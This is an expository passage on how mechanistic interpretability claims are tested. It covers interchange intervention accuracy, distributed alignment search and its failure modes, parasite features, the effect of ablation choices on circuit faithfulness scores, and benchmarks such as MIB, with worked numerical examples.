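*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show why the map matters. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Two neurons hold a slightly rotated copy of the inputs, and the network answers "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores each input separately.

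Suppose the base is (0, 1), which gives activations of about (−0.34, 0.94), and the source is (1, 1), which gives (0.60, 1.28). Taking the first input from the source should make both inputs 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". But copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false", which makes the hypothesis look wrong. If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are exactly the two inputs, and every swap matches the algorithm, because the network stores the inputs separately, though not in separate neurons.

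Swapping the first neuron gives the right answer in 15 of the 16 possible cases even without the rotation, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 94%. A high score that falls short of 100% can therefore be misleading, since the few failures may be the only informative pairs.

### What distributed alignment search learns

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions to give each variable. DAS then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.

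Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on small networks trained to compare four objects. The right answer is "true" if the first two objects match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Three algorithms solve the task perfectly but store different intermediate results. The scores below are for the first layer, and guessing would score about 50%.

| What the algorithm stores | IIA, 16 neurons | IIA, 32 neurons |
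|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 99% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 99% |
| The first object | 52% | 49% |

The outputs alone gave no reason to prefer any of these algorithms, but the swaps are strong evidence against the one that stores the first object. They don't distinguish between the other two, and they shouldn't, because a network that checks both pairs also checks the first. Both descriptions can be true, with one more complete than the other.

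Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a network has stored. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of BERT's activations that behaved with 100% IIA like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. The researchers then found that they could split this part almost perfectly into one piece for each word, so BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check scored about 50% on the network that compares objects, which suggests that this network does store whether the objects match.

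DAS trains its map on IIA, the same score that researchers then report. As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform the comparison task at chance. The search did not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because a large random network contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can exploit.

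### When the map does all the work

A rotation is a modest kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

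- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it. This can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.
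- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers. Swapping an input's activations with themselves changes nothing, so without this assumption the network and the algorithm would disagree even then.

The proof turns the map into a kind of lookup table. Suppose the map rewrites the activations for sentence 1 as (1, 1) and those for sentence 2 as (2, 2), so that either coordinate identifies the sentence. Swapping the first coordinate from sentence 2 into sentence 1 gives (2, 1), which no sentence produces by itself. To be reversible, the map has to turn (2, 1) back into some activation vector, but the choice of vector is free. Since the pair identifies both the source and the base, it determines the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore send (2, 1) to any unused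 vector that makes the network give that answer. There are infinitely many such vectors, so one is always available, and the construction can go through the network layer by layer.

An unrestricted map guarantees a perfect IIA however the network works, so a perfect IIA obtained this way can't count in favour of one hypothesis over another.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained flexible maps on actual networks, because a proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. The maps reached an IIA of over 80% on the object-comparison task in networks with random weights. The researchers also tested the hypothesis about name positions on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With random weights, every model reached an IIA of about 100%, although none could do the task. These cases lie outside the theorem, which assumes a network that gives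 the right answers. They are in a way more worrying, because an untrained network has no mechanism for doing the task.

The search sometimes failed. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed at around 50% even with flexible maps, probably because the maps weren't flexible enough. Maps for the task with names also did badly on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe their theoretical construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and the failure on new names suggests that the learned maps overfitted too.

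The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which include rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas that of the most flexible maps was close to 100% from the start. But linear maps may miss variables that networks store non-linearly. Other researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. Allowing more flexible maps, however, risks finding variables that the network doesn't represent. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to resolve it.

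Researchers had the same argument some years earlier about probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A complicated probe may learn the task itself, which makes its success uninformative. One proposal was to penalize the probe for its description length. By the same reasoning, anyone who ranks explanations by simplicity should count the alignment map as part of the explanation, so a short algorithm that needs an enormous map would not rank as simple.

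### How gender can appear to control a verb

Linear maps have a related problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which verbs are singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are".

Suppose a network follows ordinary English grammar, and one of its layers encodes the subject's gender and grammatical number as two values. The first value is −2 for masculine and +2 for feminine, and later layers don't use it to choose the verb. The second is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the network chooses a plural verb whenever this value is above zero. "Man" is then (−2, −1) and "woman" is (2, −1).

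Now suppose a researcher takes the direction halfway between these two axes, at 45 degrees to each, to be the variable in the false rule. Swapping along this direction moves the base by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(g_s-g_b)+(n_s-n_b)\right]$$

on both axes, where $g$ and $n$ are the gender and number values of the source and the base. From "woman" into "man" this is ½ × (4 + 0) = 2, so "man" moves from (−2, −1) to (0, 1). The number value is now above zero, and the network produces a plural verb.

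| Source into base | Before | After | Network's verb | False rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" into "man" | (−2, −1) | (0, 1) | plural | plural |
| "man" into "woman" | (2, −1) | (0, −3) | singular | singular |
| "man" into "man" | (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) | singular | singular |
| "woman" into "woman" | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | singular | plural |

Three of the four swaps match a rule that the network doesn't follow. The fourth swap changes nothing, and the network correctly uses a singular verb after "woman". Sutter, Yao and colleagues train their maps to leave the verb unchanged when the two subjects have the same gender, and all four swaps succeed by that standard.

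The researcher meant to intervene on gender, but the swap also changed number, and only number affected the verb. This violates Woodward's conditions because the swap affected the verb without going through gender, the supposed cause. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

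The direction at 45 degrees even passes a careless version of Craver's test, because changing the subject from "man" to "woman" changes the value along it, and changing that value changes the verb. Neither of the separate axes passes as a link between gender and the verb. The value along the gender axis changes with the subject but doesn't affect the verb, while the value along the number axis affects the verb but doesn't change with gender.

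### Reading in one direction and writing in another

This trick works with a rotation only if the network codes gender strongly enough. A rotation reads the source and changes the base along the same direction, so in the example it can shift the number value by at most half the difference in gender. With gender coded as ±0.2, the shift is at most 0.2, far too little to move the number value from −1 past zero.

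Other reversible linear maps can read along one direction, $r$, and write along another, $w$:

$$h' = h_b+\left[r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\right]w$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source. If $r$ is the gender axis and $w$ is (1, 5), a gender difference of 0.4 becomes a shift of 2 in number. "Man" moves from (−0.2, −1) to (0.2, 1), and the verb is plural again. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map that does this always exists if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the variation inside each group, and some direction controls the output.

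Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which could also stretch two of the rotated dimensions. In Pythia-1b, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb at many layers. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best such map raised the odds of the verb form required by the false rule by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did slightly better than the more flexible maps, though both reached a factor of about 12. Restricting the search to rotations therefore does not guarantee that a false rule will fail the test. By comparison, a map for a genuine feature, the subject's number in Pythia-1b, reached a factor of about 74.

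That parasite is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the verb. The other main experiment involves a hypothesis that researchers do take seriously. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B might have a variable for this carry. If it does, replacing the variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

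Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find a variable for the carry. The more flexible maps found one, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues then used them to test absurd rules in which a carry changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The maps for these rules all reached at least 96.6% accuracy. Since such maps work about equally well for false rules, their success with the carry is hardly evidence for the plausible rule.

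Removing the two dimensions that the map had found also made little difference to Llama's accuracy at addition, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that backup mechanisms could hide a larger role for the two dimensions, so this result is weaker evidence than the one with absurd rules.

### The argument about illusions

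Researchers had already disagreed about a similar problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which researchers swap activity along a direction that combines two others. One of the two distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it hardly varies between ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated. The swap uses information from the first to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the combined direction is unfaithful because it relies on activity that does not affect the rest of the network.

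Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the original paper, replied that genuine features can rely on such activity too. Suppose a network codes singular as (−1, −1) and plural as (1, 1), and later layers read only the second number. The natural direction for this feature is again at 45 degrees, and half of it is inert. But a swap along it turns a singular subject's activations into exactly those of a plural subject, so it reproduces activations the network normally produces. On this view, some of the supposed illusions come from how researchers evaluate features and which definition of causation they adopt.

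Wu and colleagues seem right that an inert part alone proves nothing. The two cases differ in the other part, the number that later layers read. In the genuine case, this number changes without a swap when the subject changes from singular to plural. In the gender example, it is −1 for both "man" and "woman", and only the swap changes it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues make much the same distinction. They call a feature parasitic if it joins two causally unrelated directions, whether or not one of them is inert, and they treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. The network may regularly use a parasitic feature's steering direction for another purpose, so the altered activations need not look unusual. The definition's main weakness is that it leaves "unrelated" partly informal. The term is easy to apply to gender and verbs, but harder to apply to carrying and the tens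 digit, which ought to be related.

### Checks that expose a false match

An IIA score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of map produced it. A researcher or agent should choose the kind of map before the search, starting with the most restricted one the hypothesis allows, and then fit the same kind of map to a few algorithms that are certainly false. The result is strong evidence if the favoured hypothesis scores 97% and the false ones score about 50%, but if they all score 97%, the ranking should not change. Running the search on a copy of the network with random weights serves the same purpose, and both controls take little effort compared with thinking up the hypothesis.

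Testing on new inputs detects maps that have memorised their training data, provided the inputs differ from that data in the right way, as the unfamiliar names did in the names task.

Parasite features can pass even this check. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B's verdict on a sentence like "The concert was impressive and rewarding" depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that the map had never seen, and swaps between the two kinds of subject still made the intended verdict about 37 times as probable relative to the alternative. The map had found one direction that really does separate food from entertainment and another that controls the verdict. Both work just as well for new words, so the result doesn't come from memorisation.

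Exposing a parasite requires separate checks of what the map reads and what it writes. The false rule about gender fails both checks. Changing only the gender axis doesn't change the verb, and ordinary sentences about men and women don't differ along the axis that controls the verb. A genuine feature, such as the subject's number, should pass both checks unless a backup mechanism masks the effect.

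In a similar test, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two dimensions that a map had found and plotted the output at each point. For ordinary number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the gender rule and the carry, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other.

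A failed check removes the support that the high score seemed to give, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Llama might still track the carry in some non-linear way, for example, and the experiment gives no new reason to believe or doubt that it does.

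## Faithfulness metrics for circuits

Interchange interventions test whether a network stores a particular variable, such as a carry. Someone who proposes a circuit usually makes a broader claim, that a small set of components does a whole task. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still behaves as it did. The result, called the circuit's faithfulness, is the score they most often use to compare circuits. It depends on the ablation method as well as on the circuit.

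### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) with everything outside $C$ ablated. Let $C\setminus K$ be the circuit without the components in $K$.

- A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the model by itself, so that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
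- It is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. For every subset $K$ of $C$, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model alike, so that $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing idle. For every component $v$ in $C$, there should be some set $K$ of the other components whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

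Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for a logit difference of 4. $C_1$ alone scores 4, so it is perfectly faithful. It isn't complete, because removing all its components leaves an empty circuit that scores 0, while removing them from the model leaves $C_2$, which still scores 4. The two circuits together are complete, but removing any single component from the pair has no effect because the other circuit takes over. The definition of minimality allows for this by letting other components be removed first. Once $C_2$ is gone, removing an essential part of $C_1$ lowers the score from 4 to 0.

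The pair meets all three criteria, but in real networks the criteria conflict. Many components slightly affect the output. Including them all makes a circuit more complete but also closer to the whole model, which is perfectly faithful and explains nothing. Faithfulness and completeness can conflict too. The IOI circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovers 87%. A simpler version, without the backup heads and the heads that make the right answer less likely, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues could more easily show that it was incomplete.

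Nobody can test completeness fully, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst subset, they found one whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, most of the original effect.

Backup heads also make it hard to tell which components a network relies on. Ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which makes the backups look more important. When they held various later heads at their normal values so that those heads could not compensate, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

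A circuit can be enough for a behaviour without being necessary for it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports small circuits that reproduce a prediction, although ablating them leaves much of the predicted word's probability intact. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse. Only large circuits could reproduce the behaviour, but ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. It's worth reporting both how well a circuit works alone and how much damage its removal does.

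### Measuring the output

The logit difference compares only two tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities $p_M$ and $p_C$ that the model and the circuit give to every possible token $t$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M\,\|\,p_C)=\sum_t p_M(t)\log\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Two other measures look at the model's own preferred answer, $\hat y$:

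$$\text{sufficiency}=p_C(\hat y)-p_M(\hat y),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p_M(\hat y)-p_{M\setminus C}(\hat y)$$

Sufficiency is high if the circuit alone is as confident as the model, and comprehensiveness is high if the model loses its confidence without the circuit. (Some researchers define sufficiency with the opposite sign.)

These measures can give very different verdicts on the same circuit. Suppose the model and a circuit assign these probabilities to the next word:

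| | "Mary" | "John" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Circuit | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 |

The model and the circuit each make "Mary" 50 times as probable as "John", so the logit difference is 3.9 for both and the circuit looks perfectly faithful. But the circuit's sufficiency is −0.45, and its KL divergence from the model is at least 0.85 nats. The logit difference is the right measure for the hypothesis that the circuit chooses between the two names. But the hypothesis that the circuit makes GPT-2 small write "Mary" is wrong, because something outside the circuit must make a name likely to come next.

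Sufficiency and comprehensiveness first became popular for a different kind of explanation, which highlights the words in a text that led a model to its answer. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that people can inflate both scores without improving the explanations. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an ordinary text, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining words. Their system gave the original model's answer to ordinary texts, reported full confidence in that answer when it detected only the highlighted words, and reported no confidence in it when it detected only the remaining words.

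This raised one highlighting method's comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for ordinary texts stayed the same. Random highlights scored 0.65 with the trick, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it.

An agent that studies a fixed network can't do this, because it can't retrain the network to recognise a test. But the trick works because the scores depend on inputs that the model doesn't normally receive, and circuit scores have a similar weakness. Ablation may put a network in a state that no ordinary sentence produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

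### What replaces the missing parts

A circuit's score depends partly on what researchers put in place of the ablated components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists zero (zero ablation), the average value (mean ablation), the value on another input (resample ablation), random noise added to the input, and the constant that harms the model's performance least (optimal ablation). Zero is an arbitrary value that isn't necessarily neutral for the network.

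To make scores comparable, many researchers subtract the score of an empty circuit, $\varnothing$, in which everything is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

The same circuit can still score differently under different ablations, as in this invented example:

| Ablation | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 = 75% |
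| Mean | 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 1.8/2 = 90% |

Averages preserve whatever is the same in every sentence, so under mean ablation an empty circuit gets half the model's score, and the circuit being tested only has to supply the rest. Wang and colleagues divided $F(C)$ by $F(M)$ without first subtracting the empty circuit's score. By that formula, the mean-ablated circuit in the table would score 95% and an empty one 50%.

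Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave the first systematic warning about this, although Zhang and Nanda had already compared a narrower range of methods. They identified six choices that researchers make:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or whole paths
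- what value to substitute
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a run on an altered input
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had made the same choices.

For the IOI circuit, the original faithfulness score of 87% came from mean ablation of heads at particular positions. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated connections instead of heads, and lower scores when they used resample ablation or ablated at every position. The published hypothesis concerns connections at particular positions. When tested that way with mean ablation, the circuit had a median score well above 100%, meaning it favored the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model did.

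The faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, while the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Scores for individual sentences varied widely in the actual experiments, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can come from large errors that cancel out.

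Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct method, because the ablation helps to define the task. They illustrate this with a small transformer that calculates the running fraction of "x"s, like the one studied in HyVE. One connection carries only the tokens' positions to the attention head. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resampling from another string of the same length leaves the information unchanged, so the connection appears unnecessary. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding methods based on resampling against a reference circuit defined by zero ablation, and none matched it perfectly. When the methods and the reference circuit used the same type of ablation, all three found the circuit perfectly.

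In IOI, too, the right ablation depends on the hypothesis. Testing a hypothesis about how GPT-2 small comes to output a name at all requires zero ablation, while mean ablation suits a hypothesis about which name it outputs, given that it will output one. An agent should therefore state which of these its hypothesis covers before choosing an ablation, and should use the same ablation for every rival hypothesis.

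### Seven choices at once

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how much such choices would change what an analyst reports about a model. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale argues that two competent analysts who study the same model with the same tool should file compatible statements.

The experiment, which Mahale published in August, used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Mahale fixed the plan before the main run and took every option from published software:

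1. Combine seven ways of searching for a circuit, seven ways of ablating, up to four kinds of altered sentence, four output measures, three thresholds, two sets of prompts and five random seeds. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations.
2. Find a circuit with each combination, keeping the smallest that meets the threshold.
3. Use fixed code to turn the circuit into a claim about where the behaviour mainly takes place (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves.
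4. Compare the claims from every pair of combinations.

Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, because no circuit met the threshold in the others. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour is located in early layers and spread over many components. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is located in late layers and in few components. Mahale's loosest standard for filing a claim required 80% agreement.

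| Held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Output measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, for random circuits | 42.3% |

On average, the discovered circuits led to more stable claims than random circuits of the same size, which is evidence that they contain real information. For circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections, however, the random ones led to more stable claims. Random circuits that large touch most or all of the network's components, so they nearly always lead to the same claim.

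The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree about the mechanism. Much of it comes from comparing circuits of 10 connections with circuits of 10,000. Comprehensiveness also accounts for 52% of the surviving claims, because nearly every combination that used it met the threshold, compared with 22% of those that used sufficiency. The published IOI circuit runs from early heads such as 2.2 to the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so "mainly early" and "mainly late" could each describe part of it.

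However, the disagreement goes beyond wording. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and circuits agreed barely more than chance about which sentences they got right (a kappa of 0.015). This makes it harder to argue that the circuits all share one mechanism. Even with size both held fixed and left out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it. The circuits came from fast automated methods, and circuits that people had checked by hand might vary less. Still, an agent that reports one circuit from one set of options has given no evidence that its claim would hold under a different set. Rerunning the search with a few other reasonable options would test whether it does.

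### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. Beating random circuits of the same size is an easy test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random ones. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three stricter tests:

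- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the inputs (40% to 60% in their experiments).
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit for comparison.

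They applied these to two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Predicting a later year | fail | fail | fail |

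A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails the equivalence test, while one that scores 2 above the model half the time and 2 below it the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation in the data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss one.

Two tests are more flexible and compare a circuit with random circuits of any chosen size. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so failing the strict tests doesn't mean it is an arbitrary collection of heads. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the circuit that handles years, with little loss of faithfulness.

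The other flexible test measures the damage from removing a circuit. When ablation used values from altered sentences (resampling), ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with resampling.

### A benchmark for circuit-finding methods

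The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, ranks methods for finding circuits instead of single circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on it. Each method supplied circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and the organisers measured faithfulness on data that the entrants had not seen. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the network, MIB's two scores are

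$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well circuits perform the task, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far they depart from the model in either direction, so zero is best. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5, higher than a perfect copy's score of 1, but CMD would be 0.5. Arad and colleagues suggest CMD for anyone who wants to explain what the model does, including what it does badly.

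For IOI in GPT-2 small, the best methods had a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On difficult science questions in Llama-3.1, the best CMD was 0.18. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the score. One entry reached 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small. It must have used different circuits for the two scores, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43.

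Newer methods have improved on some of these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that circuits from their method, JuntaLearner, had a better CMD on MIB's public test data than circuits from Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method. JuntaLearner's circuits also did better on two measures that MIB lacks. "Kill" is the damage to the task when the circuit is removed, and "net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks, so that a circuit gets little credit for containing components the network needs for everything.

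They also criticise how MIB averages over circuit sizes. A circuit containing 1% or 2% of the network counts no more than one containing 50% or 51%, although nearly every method does well at the larger sizes and a useful explanation needs a small circuit.

### What a faithfulness score leaves out

Most of these scores summarise a circuit's behaviour over many inputs, so they can miss rare cases. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. With mean ablation, the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Since the only options were the two names, the circuit answered the other 84.8% correctly.

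On new sentences, the published circuit reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. The model makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of sentences, so this hardly affects the average. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 omitted combinations of head and position, the share rose to 75.1%, while agreement on the sentences the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The published circuit may explain well how the model succeeds, but an explanation of its errors also needs the omitted combinations.

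Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the conditions that every mechanistic explanation must meet, such as being falsifiable and describing a causal chain, from the virtues that make some explanations better than others. They count faithfulness among the virtues, as a form of accuracy. This suits faithfulness scores, which come in degrees, and researchers often accept a lower score for a simpler explanation. But if a hypothesis states that certain heads do certain jobs and they don't, the hypothesis is false, and simplicity and scope can't make up for that. It seems better to treat a match with the network as a condition of truth, and a faithfulness score as fallible evidence of that match.

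Faithfulness scores can mislead in both directions. In the example with two identical circuits, $C_1$ has a perfect score but is only half of the mechanism. The claim "head 9.9 copies names" may be true, but a circuit containing only that head would score badly, because the head depends on other heads to determine where it attends. A low score is strong evidence against the claim that a circuit is enough for a task, provided the ablation suits the claim. A lead of a few points over another circuit is much weaker evidence, because scores can depend heavily on the ablation method. Zhang and colleagues found that switching from mean ablation to resampling lowered the IOI circuit's faithfulness from 0.956 to 0.644.

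Faithfulness scores also apply to a set of components, whereas a hypothesis in words describes what the components do. The agent's five hypotheses about head 9.9 all concern the same head, so no faithfulness score can rank them. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can help because it tests an algorithm. Sentences on which the hypotheses predict different answers can also help.

If GPT-2 small drops repeated names, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the model chose wrongly 0.4% of the time. A model that looked for the subject of the last clause should have done equally well on both versions, so the result favours the explanation based on repeated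 names. But the model still chose correctly in 77% of the harder cases, so that can't be the whole explanation either.

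## When incompatible explanations score equally well

In 2023, two teams published incompatible accounts of how small networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and a network with a single hidden layer learns to combine nearly every pair correctly. A year later, Wu and colleagues re-examined both accounts.

### Matrices or positions

Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network does the task this way. On their account, it looks up a matrix $\rho(a)$ and a matrix $\rho(b)$ for the two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

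$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

The trace (tr) is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and it is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Two scores of this form explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Ablating the parts of the network that the algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance, while ablating the rest did not reduce it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found neurons that check positions. Suppose someone carries out one rearrangement and then another, and the question is whether the object that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. The first rearrangement moves the object to some place $k$, and the second fills place 1 from some place $m$. The object ends in place 1 only if $k=m$. A neuron can test this by adding two numbers:

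| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for $k$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added for $m$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If $k$ and $m$ are both 2, the numbers add up to 0. If $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 2, the numbers add up to 4, and the neuron's activity rules out every answer that puts the object in place 1. If $k$ is 2 and $m$ is 4, the sum is −4, but the neuron outputs zero for any negative sum, so these cases need a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five questions like this, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify any rearrangement without multiplying matrices.

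Much of the evidence for matrices fits this account equally well. For the most important matrices in these networks, the trace equals the number of objects that the candidate answer and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts matching positions would therefore produce the same pattern of logits. Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix multiplication itself, except in the trivial case of one-by-one matrices. They also made every neuron respond to negative sums as well as positive ones, which should help if their account is right. The average loss over 128 networks fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$.

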